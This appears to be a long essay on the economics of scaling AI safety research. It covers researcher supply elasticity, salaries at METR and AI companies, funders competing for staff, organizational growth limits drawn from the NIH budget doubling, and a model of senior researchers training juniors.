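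Most of these studies compare firms, which can hide effects on the whole market. Thomson and Jensen give a hypothetical example in which subsidized and unsubsidized firms recruit from the same pool of researchers. The subsidy raises pay at all of them, so comparing the two groups shows no wage effect. It also moves researchers to the subsidized firms, which makes it look as if those firms have created jobs. This may have happened in Flanders. *Who writes the pay slip?* found that subsidies there raised research spending, employment and wages at the firms that got them, but could not rule out partial crowding out.

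### Better people, and more people later

Higher pay might buy better researchers. If an organization pays 20% more and its new hires get 20% more done, it gets the same amount of work per dollar, and headcount understates what the money achieved. Thomson and Jensen concede that neither they nor anyone before them could observe skill, so this remains possible. The explanation is quite plausible for a single employer. It is weaker for a whole field, because employers often hire better researchers from each other, and average quality rises only if the money attracts able people from outside or keeps them from going elsewhere. It also fits the Howell and Brown result poorly, because there the higher earnings went to people the firms had already hired.

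The second reply to Goolsbee is that higher pay draws in newcomers, which he accepted. According to Forbes ASAP, he thought raising everyone's salary was a very roundabout way to get more people into science. But it can work quickly. Freeman and Salzman, in *Engineering in a Global Economy*, report that when oil companies started hiring petroleum engineers again in the early 2000s, after decades of hiring very few, they raised starting salaries. The number of graduates began to climb within two or three years, and by 2012 it was five times its 2005–06 level.

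National data over longer periods also link larger budgets to more researchers. mattsclancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* summarizes work by Fieldhouse and Mertens on American research budgets since 1947. They examined 218 large changes in five agencies' budgets and tried to exclude those caused by the state of the economy. The numbers of new PhDs and researchers tended to rise after budget increases. Productivity also rose, but 8 to 15 years later.

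A field can therefore have a low elasticity this year and a high one later. David and Hall (2000) argued in *Heart of Darkness* that economists need to separate short-run from long-run elasticities when comparing estimates, as part of their attempt to explain why studies of public research funding so often contradict each other. The first and third rows of the table show the difference if we treat them as the short run and the long run. A doubled budget at first buys 26% more researchers at 59% higher pay. Once newcomers arrive, it supports 68% more researchers at 19% higher pay. Between the two, pay has to fall by a quarter, or at least stop rising while pay elsewhere catches up.

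That fall can hurt the people who trained when pay was high. Students respond to today's salaries but graduate years later, when so many others have done the same that jobs are scarce. Enrollment then drops and the next shortage begins, a cycle economists call a cobweb. Two of the largest petroleum engineering departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, limited their growth because they feared such a collapse, but other universities expanded.

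AI safety may already show the early part of this pattern. The number of people finishing fellowships suggests that supply has responded at the entry level, where training takes months, but employers still struggle to fill senior posts. Higher pay can't produce someone with five years of experience in less than about five years. For a funder who expects AGI sooner than that, the relevant figure is the short-run elasticity of supply for senior staff, which may be very low.

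### What AI researchers earn

Advertised pay at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI systems' capabilities and risks, gives some idea of the top of the nonprofit market. METR's *Research Stream Lead*, online in December 2025, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, dated March 10 in the job board Jobera's copy (2026), offered the same range for research staff at several levels. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, online in August 2026, offered the highest range, $286,000 to $503,000.

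The figures for AI companies are less direct. *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*, from the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua, reports Business Insider's analysis of Anthropic's visa applications for foreign staff. The applications list base salaries, without bonuses or stock, and don't separate safety research from other technical work. For OpenAI, Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out* reports a Wall Street Journal finding about stock compensation in 2025, averaged over about 4,000 employees of all kinds.

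| Employer and role | Date | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research scientist | May 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, research engineer | May 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, research engineer or scientist | April 2025 | $158,000–$276,000 |
| METR, research staff | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, evaluation staff | August 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Anthropic, technical staff (Finance.ua) | 2026 | $134,000–$1,380,000, base only |
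| Anthropic, reinforcement learning researcher (Finance.ua) | 2026 | $113,000–$500,000, base only |
| OpenAI, average employee (Wilkins) | 2025 | $1,500,000, stock only |

METR's lowest advertised pay for research staff rose by 58% between April 2025 and March 2026. This overstates the raise for any given person, because the 2026 advertisement combined ordinary and more senior research posts. The top of the range hasn't climbed steadily, since METR was already offering engineers up to $420,000 in 2024. Base salaries at a well-funded nonprofit overlap with those at Anthropic, apart from a few very high ones. The larger difference is in stock, since an average OpenAI employee received more than three times METR's top research salary in stock alone.

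The largest offers are far higher, and reports about them conflict. In July 2025, news spread that Meta was offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence laboratory. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making such offers, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also said they were real. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of compensation. The highest reported figure is for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. According to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, Meta's offer to him could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price.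 He declined it, joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.

A safety funder can learn little from such offers about what an ordinary researcher costs, but they do show how the companies think about pay. 宁明亮Seerning argues that a company bases its offer on what it would lose if a rival hired the person. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, so someone who prevents one failed run may save tens of millions. Almost any salary is also small next to the more than $700 billion that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend on data centers and chips in 2026.

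### Why safety funders mostly pay the going rate

Philanthropists who fund AI safety are price-takers in the market for machine learning engineers, meaning they are too small to affect salaries much. They are likely to commit $1 billion to $2 billion to AI safety in 2026, while OpenAI's stock compensation alone came to about $6 billion in 2025 (4,000 people at $1.5 million each), at least three times as much. Doubling safety grants would hardly change what a good engineer can earn, but if company demand doubled, salaries would rise a great deal and safety organizations would have to pay more to keep their current staff.

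Being small has an advantage, which is that a small field can draw people from a much larger one. The number of people available to it is the total number of qualified researchers minus those whom other employers want at that level of pay. When pay rises by 1%, the total grows a little and other employers hire a little less. The small field gets both:

ε_field = ε_total × (L_total / L_field) + d × (L_other / L_field)

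Here *d* is the percentage by which other employers cut their hiring when pay rises by 1%. Suppose 2% of all machine learning researchers work in safety, and ε_total and *d* are both 0.5. The elasticity of supply to safety is then 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 49 = 49.5. Supply to safety is practically unlimited at the going rate, even though supply to machine learning as a whole is inelastic.

That is too optimistic, because it assumes that any machine learning researcher can and would do safety work. If only a tenth of those outside the field are suitable and willing, the elasticity falls to about 5.4, and doubling the budget still multiplies the number of researchers by 1.8. Hardly anyone outside the field can already lead a safety research project, so for research leads the elasticity is back to something like 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the ordering is probably right, because engineers, unlike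 research leads, are easy to find at market pay.

According to Fornaro, a study by Moretti and Wilson found that American states that gave tax credits to biotech research attracted star scientists. The world's supply of star scientists is nearly fixed in the short run, but one state can get more of them by outbidding the others. It is less clear whether the world gains any research when they move.

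For a price-taker, the conversion function looks quite different from x^0.3. Headcount is simply the budget divided by the going rate:

L = S / w(t)

where *w(t)* moves with the companies' demand. If the budget doubles while market pay rises by 30%, the funder can support 54% more researchers. If the budget then stays the same and pay rises by another 30%, the funder can support only 18% more than at the start. Under x^0.3, a constant budget buys the same amount every year. A funder who saves money to hire later therefore needs to know whether it will grow faster than salaries.

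Pay could also fall. 宁明亮Seerning expects the premium to last only as long as the companies' cash does, and notes that Amazon's capital spending was about to exceed its operating cash flow. A slump in AI investment would make researchers cheaper for everyone still hiring, but the safety funders' own wealth, much of it tied to technology stocks, could fall at the same time.

### People who accept less

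Many people would take lower pay for work they believe in, but some would accept a larger cut than others, so the field has to offer higher salaries to attract more of them. Suppose AI companies offer 100 qualified people $1 million each. Ten care enough about independent safety work to do it for $300,000, another ten would need $400,000, and a further twenty would need $600,000. If the field pays everyone the same, ten researchers cost $3 million a year, twenty cost $8 million and forty cost $24 million. The first doubling multiplies the budget by 2.7 and the second by 3, even though the companies haven't raised their offers, because hiring less committed people means raising everyone's pay. An organization that bases its estimate on the salaries of its first ten researchers can badly underestimate the cost of employing forty.

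Direct evidence on how much pay people give up to do research is thin and comes from research jobs in general. *How large is the compensating wage differential for R&D workers?* (2009) found that research workers earned about 3.5% less than comparable people in other jobs. It also asked people what pay they would accept or give up for a research job, and estimated preference parameters of 0.19 to 0.22 from their answers. If those are shares of pay, people value doing research several times more than the wage data suggest. Both results could be true, because able people are more likely to go into research and would earn more in any job, which would hide some of their sacrifice in the wage comparison.

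In AI the sacrifice can be far larger. Someone who turns down an average OpenAI stock package for METR's top research salary takes a pay cut of at least 70%, before counting the OpenAI salary. But many METR employees may never have had such an offer, so the gap between the two pay scales may overstate what they gave up.

Concern about AI doesn't always favor nonprofits, either. A researcher who wants to make AI safer can join a safety team inside a company, with more computing power and much higher pay. The nonprofit has to offer something the company can't, such as the freedom to publish criticism. Events can shift this balance without any change in pay. 凤凰网科技 reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, worried that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might not be able to control. A wave of such resignations would raise *A* in the supply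 curve, giving the field more researchers at every salary.

Higher pay might also attract more applicants who care little about the work. When a job pays a third of what candidates could earn elsewhere, the employer can be fairly sure that anyone who applies cares about the work. At market pay, the employer has to judge this in other ways. But low pay also excludes committed people with children, debts or relatives to support. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how much the job relies on trust.

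### Funders who bid for the same people

A safety organization that raises its pay will often find its new hires at other safety organizations. Suppose two funders each spend $30 million a year and each support 100 senior researchers at $300,000. The elasticity for the field is 0.5, and one funder doubles its budget:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the funder that doubled its budget | 100 | 153 |
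| Researchers at the other funder | 100 | 76 |
| All researchers | 200 | 229 |
| Pay | $300,000 | $393,000 |

When the first funder doubles its budget, it gains 53 researchers, but the field gains only 29. The other 24 come from the second funder, which can no longer afford them on its unchanged budget. Looking only at its own hiring, the first funder might wrongly conclude that supply is fairly elastic, at about 1.6. If the second funder then doubles its budget to win the researchers back, each funder ends up with 126 researchers at a salary of $476,000. Each has acted reasonably, but together they have spent 59% of the new money on raises.

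Meta's recent history suggests that a bidding war can add few researchers. According to figures from the data firm People in AI, cited by 宁明亮Seerning, the company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. It might have lost even more without the high offers, so the money may still have been well spent for Meta. Across the industry, though, much of this was the same people moving between employers. The commentary also treats the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers, 0.8 years, as a sign of high turnover, but fast hiring can also produce a median that low. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. If that happened within a year, at least 60% of them had joined during that year, so the median had to be below one year even if nobody left.

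Moving staff between employers can still be worth paying for, because a researcher may do better work at an organization with a stronger team. David and Hall raised a similar question about government research, asking whether it is necessarily bad for public money to displace private research. They noted that companies racing for the same prize can spend too much on duplicate work, although they saw little evidence that this was common. The question matters more in AI safety because some funders think that faster progress in AI is itself dangerous. If they hired someone away from a company's race to build stronger models, they would count both the slower race and the added safety research as gains. Hiring someone from that company's safety team would mostly move existing safety work to a new employer at a higher salary.

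Funders could avoid some of the bidding by agreeing on salary ranges, but this would make it harder for them to compete with the companies, and agreements among employers to hold down pay can break competition law. Funders could take the simpler precaution of asking what each planned hire would otherwise do. A grant that hires an engineer from advertising adds a researcher to the field, while one that hires a project leader from another safety group may leave that group with an unfinished project and a vacancy.

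### Researchers who no longer need a salary

Stock affects the supply of researchers through their wealth rather than their pay, so the curve at the start of this section can't show its effects. Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026, according to Finance.ua, and options that staff had received a year or two earlier became worth millions. Someone with $10 million invested at a real return of 4% has $400,000 a year without working. They could join a nonprofit for a token salary, give money to one, start a company or stop working.

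Before that, stock mostly keeps people where they are. A researcher who has to stay two more years to collect $3 million in shares would lose all of it by leaving now, and no safety nonprofit can replace that money. According to the analytics firm SignalFire, cited by Finance.ua, Anthropic retains staff better than most other laboratories because its valuation is rising. Shares in unlisted companies are also hard to turn into cash. 宁明亮Seerning notes that staff depend on occasional share sales that outside buyers agree to fund, and that ordinary employees' options may become worthless when a larger company hires away the founders and leaves the rest of the firm behind.

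A stock market listing would change this for many people at once. Nobody knows how many of them would then go into safety work, but the best-known departures of 2026 don't suggest that many would. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found an AI startup, while two other well-known researchers left OpenAI for Google and Meta. This is weak evidence, because people who leave for quieter jobs get less press.

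For those who do become rich, the elasticity with respect to pay is close to zero, because raising a nonprofit's salary offer from $400,000 to $500,000 means little to someone with $20 million. They may care much more about the research question, their colleagues and how much of their time goes into administration. A funder that wants to recruit them would probably do better to spend the extra $100,000 on an assistant or computing.

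## How fast can research organizations grow?

An organization that pays enough to attract good researchers still can't put many of them to work at once. Its most experienced people, whose own research is worth the most, usually have to choose and train the new hires, so rapid growth has an adjustment cost in lost research time on top of the new salaries.

The economist Edith Penrose gave the classic version of this argument in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A firm can hire managers from outside, but they can't run it well until they have worked with its existing managers, who also have to plan the expansion. The number of existing managers therefore limits how much the firm can expand in any period, even if it can borrow as much as it likes. Once the newcomers have settled in, the firm has more experienced managers and can expand again, so the limit applies to how fast it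 grows and not to how large it eventually gets.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training from programmers who are already behind, someone has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep each other informed. A team of *n* people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so growing from 10 to 20 people raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying outrageously, and research is often easier to divide than an operating system, since two groups studying separate questions hardly need to talk. But some safety work has a deadline, such as testing a model before an AI company releases it, and adding five people in the last month would probably slow that work down.

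### Ten researchers hire ten more

Suppose an organization with ten researchers hires ten more. For a year, each newcomer takes up half of one experienced researcher's time and produces a fifth as much research as an experienced researcher working full time. Training takes up five of the original team's ten researcher-years, leaving five for research, and the newcomers add two. First-year output therefore falls from 10 researcher-years to 7. From the second year on, all twenty are fully productive, and output rises to 20 researcher-years per year.

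At the end of the first year the organization is 3 researcher-years behind where it would have been without hiring. It then produces 10 more researcher-years a year than before, so it catches up about 16 months from the start. If the deadline is one year away, the organization has paid ten extra salaries and done less research, but over two years it does 27 researcher-years of work instead of 20.

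The payback time for other numbers is

payback time = T × (1 + (s − p) / q)

where *T* is the length of the training period, *s* is the share of an experienced researcher's time that each newcomer takes up, *p* is the newcomer's output during training and *q* is the newcomer's output afterward. With the figures above, this gives 1 × (1 + 0.3) = 1.3 years. If training takes six months, the hiring pays back in about eight. If the newcomers never get beyond 60% of an experienced researcher's output, it takes 18 months. Someone who produces more during training than they take from others (*p* greater than *s*) is a gain from the first day, which may well be true of an engineer who has done similar work elsewhere.

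In the same example, the ten original researchers could train at most twenty newcomers at once. Doing so would take all their time, and the whole organization would produce 4 researcher-years, which few directors would accept. A director who wants experienced researchers to keep at least 80% of their time for research can add at most 40% to the staff each year (0.2 ÷ 0.5), so doubling takes about two years. This limit follows from how much supervision newcomers need, though it can look too cautious to a funder.

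### The price of speed

Hiring more slowly doesn't make training any cheaper in this example. Each newcomer costs a net 0.3 researcher-years whether ten arrive together or one at a time. In practice the cost per newcomer probably rises when many arrive at once. Interviewers get less choosy by the ninth and tenth posts, experienced staff have to switch between more trainees, and newcomers end up learning from other newcomers. Economists usually represent this with a quadratic cost:

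C = (φ/2) × h² / L

Here *h* is the number of hires per year, *L* is the size of the workforce and φ (phi) sets how costly fast hiring is. Because *h* is squared, doubling the number of hires quadruples the cost. The cost is divided by *L* because a large organization can absorb ten people more easily than a small one. One more hire costs φ × h / L, which rises in proportion to the number of people hired that year.

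φ must be 0.6 researcher-years to match the example, in which adding ten hires to a workforce of ten takes 3 researcher-years. The first hire then takes almost no time, and the tenth takes nearly 0.6 researcher-years.

Now suppose the organization spreads *H* hires evenly over *n* years. If *L* stays fixed, it pays for H/n hires in each of *n* years:

n × (φ/2) × (H/n)² / L = (φ/2) × H² / (n × L)

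Spreading the hires evenly over *n* years therefore divides the total by *n*. Ten hires use 3 researcher-years if they all join in one year, 1.5 if they join over two years and 0.6 over five. In reality *L* grows as people join, which reduces the total a little further. Hiring five people into a workforce of ten and then five into a workforce of fifteen uses 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 researcher-years.

This is the standard argument for growing gradually, but the formula covers only the cost of hiring. It leaves out the research that the later hires would have done if they had come earlier. If newcomers contribute fully from their second year, research output looks like this:

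| | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Ten hires at once | 7 | 20 | 20 | 47 |
| Five hires, then five more | 9.25 | 14.5 | 20 | 43.75 |

Spreading out the hires avoids 1.75 researcher-years of disruption and saves five salaries, but it loses 5 researcher-years because five people start a year later. Hiring everyone at once therefore yields 3.25 more researcher-years for five more salaries, or about 1.5 salaries per researcher-year. A funder who values the research at more than that should prefer the faster schedule. If φ is twice as high, the price rises to 3.3 salaries per researcher-year. The slower schedule produces more research only when φ exceeds about 1.7, and at that level hiring ten people at once would eliminate most of the first year's output.

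Nobody seems to have estimated φ for AI safety organizations. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) cites several studies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other kinds of investment. Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that these costs rise more than proportionately with the size of the change, reasoning that building five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one. That seems right for supervision, but less clearly so for recruitment, where writing the advertisement, designing the work test and setting up the interviews take about as long for one hire as for five. Fixed costs like these favor hiring in batches. They concede in a note that if most of the adjustment cost were fixed, a sudden increase would be better than a gradual one, though they think this unlikely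 for a whole field.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

American biomedicine is probably the best-documented case of a research field growing quickly and then stopping. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of academic biomedical research in the United States, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Hollon, in *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*, reported a 14% increase for the 2001 fiscal year, and Agres (2003), in *Final 2003 funding*, put the last of these increases at 16.2%. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and the budget hardly changed in 2006 and 2007. Adjusted for consumer prices, the NIH budget was 6.6% smaller in 2007 than in 2004.

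Higher prices seem to have absorbed only a small part of the increase. Freeman and Van Reenen put real growth over the five years at 76% using consumer prices and 66% using an index of biomedical research costs, which implies that research costs rose about 6% more than consumer prices. Scientists' salaries rose much more when federal research spending surged after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a difference the two economists attribute to immigration. By the 1990s American laboratories could recruit from the whole world, and much of the growth in postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate working in a senior scientist's laboratory) came from people born abroad. The trouble that followed therefore came mostly from the speed of growth, and much less from pay.

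The NIH's most important awards are R01 grants, each of which supports a scientist and a small team. For new R01 projects, the figures were as follows:

| Year | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $383,000 |

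Total spending on these grants slightly more than doubled between 1997 and 2003, but the number of grants rose by only 30%. The average grant grew by 59%. A bigger grant can pay for more postdocs, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted, but the number of independent projects grew far less than spending did.

The success rate held steady while funding was growing, then fell by a third within three years of the last large increase. The NIH paid for about as many research grants in total in 2006 as in 2003, so the shortage fell mainly on scientists applying for new grants or renewals. There were also more applicants, because laboratories had spent five years expanding. First-time applicants did worst, with their success rate falling from 22.7% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2003 and 14.7% in 2006.

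Scientists responded to worse odds by applying more often, and Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a simple model. Suppose a grant is worth *V*, an application costs *c* and each application succeeds with probability *p*. One application is worth pV − c. A scientist can only use one grant, so a second application helps only when the first fails, and it adds

p × (1 − p) × V − c

For a star who wins 90% of the time, a second application adds 0.09V before subtracting the effort of applying. If the star's chances drop to 50%, it adds 0.25V, nearly three times as much. So when grants become scarce, some of the best scientists start writing two proposals instead of one, and other scientists have to review them all. By 2007, researchers were submitting about two applications for each new grant they won, and the NIH budget doesn't count the effort of writing and reviewing them.

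Young researchers bore much of the adjustment after the NIH budget stopped doubling. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences by 13%, but neither group grew afterward. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s found academic jobs, while at most 20 to 30% of those in the 2000s could expect to. Ten years after the doubling, Pacific Standard's *How We're Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health* (2013) reported that grant success rates were at historic lows and that the share of laboratories headed by young scientists had fallen to nearly half its 1998 level.

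This decline began before the doubling. Between 1980 and 2005, the share of R01 grants that went to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22% to 3%, and the number of postdocs had been rising quickly since the early 1980s. The doubling brought more people into a career that was already getting harder to enter, shortly before funding stopped growing.

### Was it still worth doing?

Extra research from the jump in NIH funding is surprisingly hard to find. Frederick Sachs, writing in The Scientist's *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, expected a matching jump in biomedical publications. The number of American papers rose, but Freeman and Van Reenen describe the growth as steady, much as it had been before. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made little difference to how much a scientist published.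 This result is weaker than it seems, because the scientists who missed out may have found money elsewhere.

In the working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) studied a multibillion-dollar shift in the NIH budget and found that scientists published 14% fewer papers when more money came in. He suggests that better-funded scientists may choose safer, more average projects. By contrast, McNally (2012), in *Advocacy*, claimed that doubling the NIH budget had effectively doubled scientific output. Her evidence was the number of PubMed results for "cancer" and "cardiovascular", but PubMed includes medical papers from all over the world, so that number would have risen even if American scientists had published nothing new.

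Patents provide better evidence of the money's value. NIH review rules sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons that have little to do with its promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used this to isolate the effect of funding, and found that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. If the additional $13 billion a year after the doubling had been equally productive, it would have led to about 3,000 more patents a year. But the estimate is for NIH funding in general, and the dispute is about whether money works equally well when it arrives very quickly.

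The doubling can also look better when compared with the realistic alternatives. Its supporters in Congress originally wanted to double the budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose five. At the slower pace, the budget would have reached about $20 billion by 2003. If Congress had then frozen it anyway, biomedical research would have had $7 billion a year less. A slower increase might have annoyed fewer people and lasted longer, but nobody can know that, and a research agency that turns down money in a good year can't count on being offered it again.

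Freeman and Van Reenen accept that sharp increases are sometimes better than gradual growth in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Their longer paper leaves out nearly every advantage of getting results earlier, beyond ordinary discounting, because they argue that such gains would eventually diminish until adjustment costs mattered more. This simplification is reasonable for an agency that expects to fund biology forever, but the case for going slowly is considerably weaker for a funder who thinks AI might transform the world in three years, since that funder is paying mostly for early results.

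But a sudden stop would probably do more damage in AI safety. The NIH budget took five years to double, an average of 14% a year, while Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments should nearly triple in one year. The field also depends heavily on that one foundation. If its assets lost half their value in a stock market crash, many organizations would have to shrink at the same time, and the fellows now in training would be looking for jobs that year.

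### How fast have safety organizations grown?

METR has grown slowly for such a well-funded organization. Beth Barnes founded it alone in 2022 as part of another nonprofit. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported a staff of 20 some time after METR became independent in December 2023. In 2026, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put the staff at 30, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, drawing on Business Insider, put it at about 35. If the first and last counts are about two years apart, METR has grown by about a third a year.

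A shortage of money doesn't explain METR's pace of growth. METR secured around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to Business Standard. Even at $1 million per employee per year, that would pay the current staff for two years. Barnes said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the problem was talent. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions heavy investment in hiring. Part of the difficulty may have been internal. An undated METR advertisement, *Head of People*, is for someone to design recruitment plans, help grade work tests and create the systems that new staff need. An organization still building those systems will find it hard to take on many people, even if many good candidates apply.

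Demand for the same people may soon grow. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff independent auditors of AI companies on the scale a strict Massachusetts bill would require, and that training them may take longer than many people realize. Such a law could increase both METR's workload and the competition for its staff in the same year.

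The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has grown larger. An older description on its website put its technical staff at over 30, and it now gives the number as more than 100. Besides its budget, the institute offers researchers things that most nonprofits can't, including large computing resources and priority access to the leading models. Being part of a government also slows it down. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and slow security clearance can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Coefficient Giving is funding Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute lists as its chief scientist, to lead Resolution, so the growth of one organization may deprive another of a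 senior leader who took years to find.

Kairos (2026), which runs training programs for people entering AI safety, has grown fastest of the three. It had three employees in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year. For most of its history it stayed small on purpose. It chose programs that cost little for each extra participant, and its small staff expanded one of them from 15 student organizers per semester to more than 100. In February it decided to grow, partly because more funding was available and partly because it had become more confident that it could run ambitious projects. It then raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund two years of work.

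Kairos couldn't have grown this fast under the training figures in the worked example. If each newcomer takes half of someone's time for a year, three people can train at most six newcomers, and Kairos added nine. Either its new staff needed much less training than a junior researcher does, or the first of them were soon helping to train the rest. People can probably also learn to run a workshop faster than a research project. Kairos's budget of $50 million over two years averages $25 million a year, or about $1.4 million per employee even with a staff of 18. Most of that presumably goes to participants, mentors, events and grants, so the organization can spend far more without hiring in proportion.

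One reader of the announcement warned that Kairos was overestimating how clearly it could judge success in so many new areas. The reader argued that organizations growing this fast should be ready to fire people, because otherwise nobody will know how to steer them. The quadratic formula does not account for bad hires made in a rushed round, who can take up more of a manager's time in their second year than in their first.

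### Missing managers and operations staff

A group of five researchers can get by without much management, but a group of twenty needs people to handle payroll, contracts, visas, office space and hiring, and to notice when a project is going badly. If the organization can't find them, researchers do this work themselves, often without much experience.

The shortage of senior operations staff may be part of a wider one. Kairos argued in April 2026 that generalists, people who can run programs, manage staff or start organizations, had replaced researchers as the field's biggest gap. Kairos has an interest in this conclusion, because it helps run a residency that trains generalists. But its own vacancies fit the argument. It has 12 people and ten vacancies, five of them for the head of a team or program. This is a clear example of Penrose's problem, because the new heads will have to manage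 and hire for their teams before they have had much time to learn how the organization works.

Most of a good operations lead's value appears in other people's output, so it is easy to underestimate. If twenty researchers each spend a tenth of their time on administration, the organization loses two researcher-years every year. Someone who halves that burden frees one of them, before counting any improvement in hiring. Advertised pay doesn't seem to reflect this. METR offered $209,000 to $276,000 in an undated posting for *Head of Operations*, while its research posts in 2026 went up to $450,000 or more. The comparison is loose because the dates may differ. The gap may also reflect operations managers' lower-paying alternatives, since AI companies compete much less intensely for them.

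The supply of managers and operations staff to a field this small should be very elastic, because many thousands of people have run the operations of a hospital department, a charity or a software company. It stops being elastic when employers insist that candidates already know AI safety well, which leaves them a few hundred people to choose from. Some roles do need that knowledge, such as deciding which research programs to run. But an experienced finance or personnel manager can probably learn enough about AI safety in a few months, while a 25-year-old researcher needs many years to become an experienced manager. Much of the shortage may therefore come from how organizations recruit, and they could reduce it fairly cheaply by considering more candidates from outside the field.

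### Which limits can money remove?

Money is most useful for the parts of growth that an organization can outsource. It can pay a recruiter to search for candidates, a law firm to handle visas and an accountant to run the payroll, which gives experienced researchers more time for research or for newcomers. An organization can also pay more for people who need less training. If a newcomer takes only a quarter of an experienced researcher's time and produces half of a full researcher's output from the start, the organization's total output never dips. But many such people already work at other safety organizations, which then have to replace them.

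Funders can also reduce the harm from sudden stops. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a "stabilization" payment to research grants, which universities would keep in reserve to support researchers when budgets stopped growing. They had little evidence on how well it would work. For a safety organization, the equivalent is a longer grant or a year's salaries in the bank. This reduces research somewhat now, since the money sits idle, but it also makes a nonprofit job less risky for someone leaving a secure post.

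Money has much less effect on how long colleagues take to learn to trust each other's judgment, or on how many newcomers a good research lead can supervise. Donations can't speed up British security clearances, because only the government can change the rules. When money seems to buy a trained team overnight, the team usually already existed. For example, Kairos grew partly by taking over SPAR, now the field's largest research training program, and the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops. A takeover like this can save a year or more of building, and the programs may run better under new management, but it doesn't immediately add experienced people to the field.

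## How many newcomers can experienced researchers train?

Senior researchers can set a research direction and supervise others without a supervisor of their own. A field gains them only by training them or recruiting them from other fields. Learning to lead research usually takes much longer than settling into a new job, and the field's existing senior researchers are best placed to teach it. Their number therefore limits how fast the field can grow.

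### Juniors and seniors

Suppose every researcher is either a junior or a senior. Each senior supervises *k* juniors, and juniors take *T* years on average to finish training. A share *p* of them then stay as seniors, and a fraction δ (delta) of existing seniors leave each year. If there are *S* seniors and every place under them is full, there are k × S juniors, of whom one in *T* finishes each year. The number of seniors then changes by

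dS/dt = p × k × S / T − δ × S

Dividing by *S* gives the fastest growth rate the field can keep up:

g = k × p / T − δ

Nobody seems to have measured these inputs for AI safety, so these values are illustrative. With k = 3, p = 0.5, T = 4 and δ = 0.1, a field of 100 seniors has 300 juniors. In a year, 75 juniors finish, about 37 of them stay, and 10 seniors leave, so the number of seniors grows by 27.5%. The number of juniors can grow just as fast, because each new senior takes on three. Growing continuously at this rate, the field doubles in about 2.5 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.275). If each senior could supervise four juniors, the field would grow 40% a year and double in about 1.7 years.

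These figures are generous, because the formula lets a quarter of the juniors finish each year however recently they arrived. If every junior needs exactly four years, this year's new seniors come from the intake of four years ago, when the field was smaller. The growth rate then has to satisfy

g + δ = k × p × g / (e^(g × T) − 1)

In this version, the field grows only 16.5% a year with three juniors per senior, doubling in 4.2 years, and 21.5% a year with four, doubling in 3.2 years. In practice some people learn faster than others, and the actual growth rate probably lies between the two versions.

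McAleese's estimate that technical staff grew by 21% a year also lies between them, but this doesn't confirm the model, because the inputs are made up and headcount can grow for a while without any new seniors. If a field goes from one junior per senior to three, its headcount doubles from two people per senior to four, but the number of people who can lead research stays the same. This growth stops when the seniors can't take on any more juniors.

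### What money can change

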